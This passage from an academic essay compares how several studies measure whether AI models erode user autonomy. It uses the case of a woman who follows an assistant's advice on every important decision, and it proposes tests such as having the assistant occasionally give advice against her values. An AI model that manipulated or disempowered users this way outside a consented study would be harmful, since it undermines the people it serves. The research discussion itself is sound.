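Some of these matches are loose. Sharma and colleagues treat values as something each person must discover for herself, which fits Dworkin's 1976 formula, but they also count a false belief as disempowering even when nobody meant to deceive her. Sturgeon and colleagues combine two ideas that can conflict. They defer to the user's values, however odd, when testing for value manipulation, but penalise an assistant for doing what the user asks when testing how it handles important decisions.

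Different studies would give different results for the woman who has followed an engine's advice for ten years. Suppose she now asks an assistant about every important decision, does what it suggests, and is glad she did. Sharma and colleagues' method would probably flag her conversations for action distortion. Sturgeon and colleagues would give the assistant a lower score for deciding for her. In a survey, she might report that she feels entirely in control. By Yang's standard, the assistant has done nothing wrong, because it has never departed from an instruction.

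On Dworkin's 1988 account, what matters is whether the woman can still question the arrangement and end it, and none of these studies measures that. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez come closer in *Autonomy by Design* (2025), where they argue that AI can damage the competence that autonomy requires. It usually gives no sign when it is failing, so people can't tell when to start thinking for themselves. They cite a study in which students wrote better feedback on one another's work with an AI tool, then shorter and more generic feedback once researchers took the tool away. Researchers might test the woman in the same way, by asking her to make her decisions without the assistant for a month. With her consent, they could also have the assistant occasionally give her advice that goes against what she cares about, and see whether she notices.
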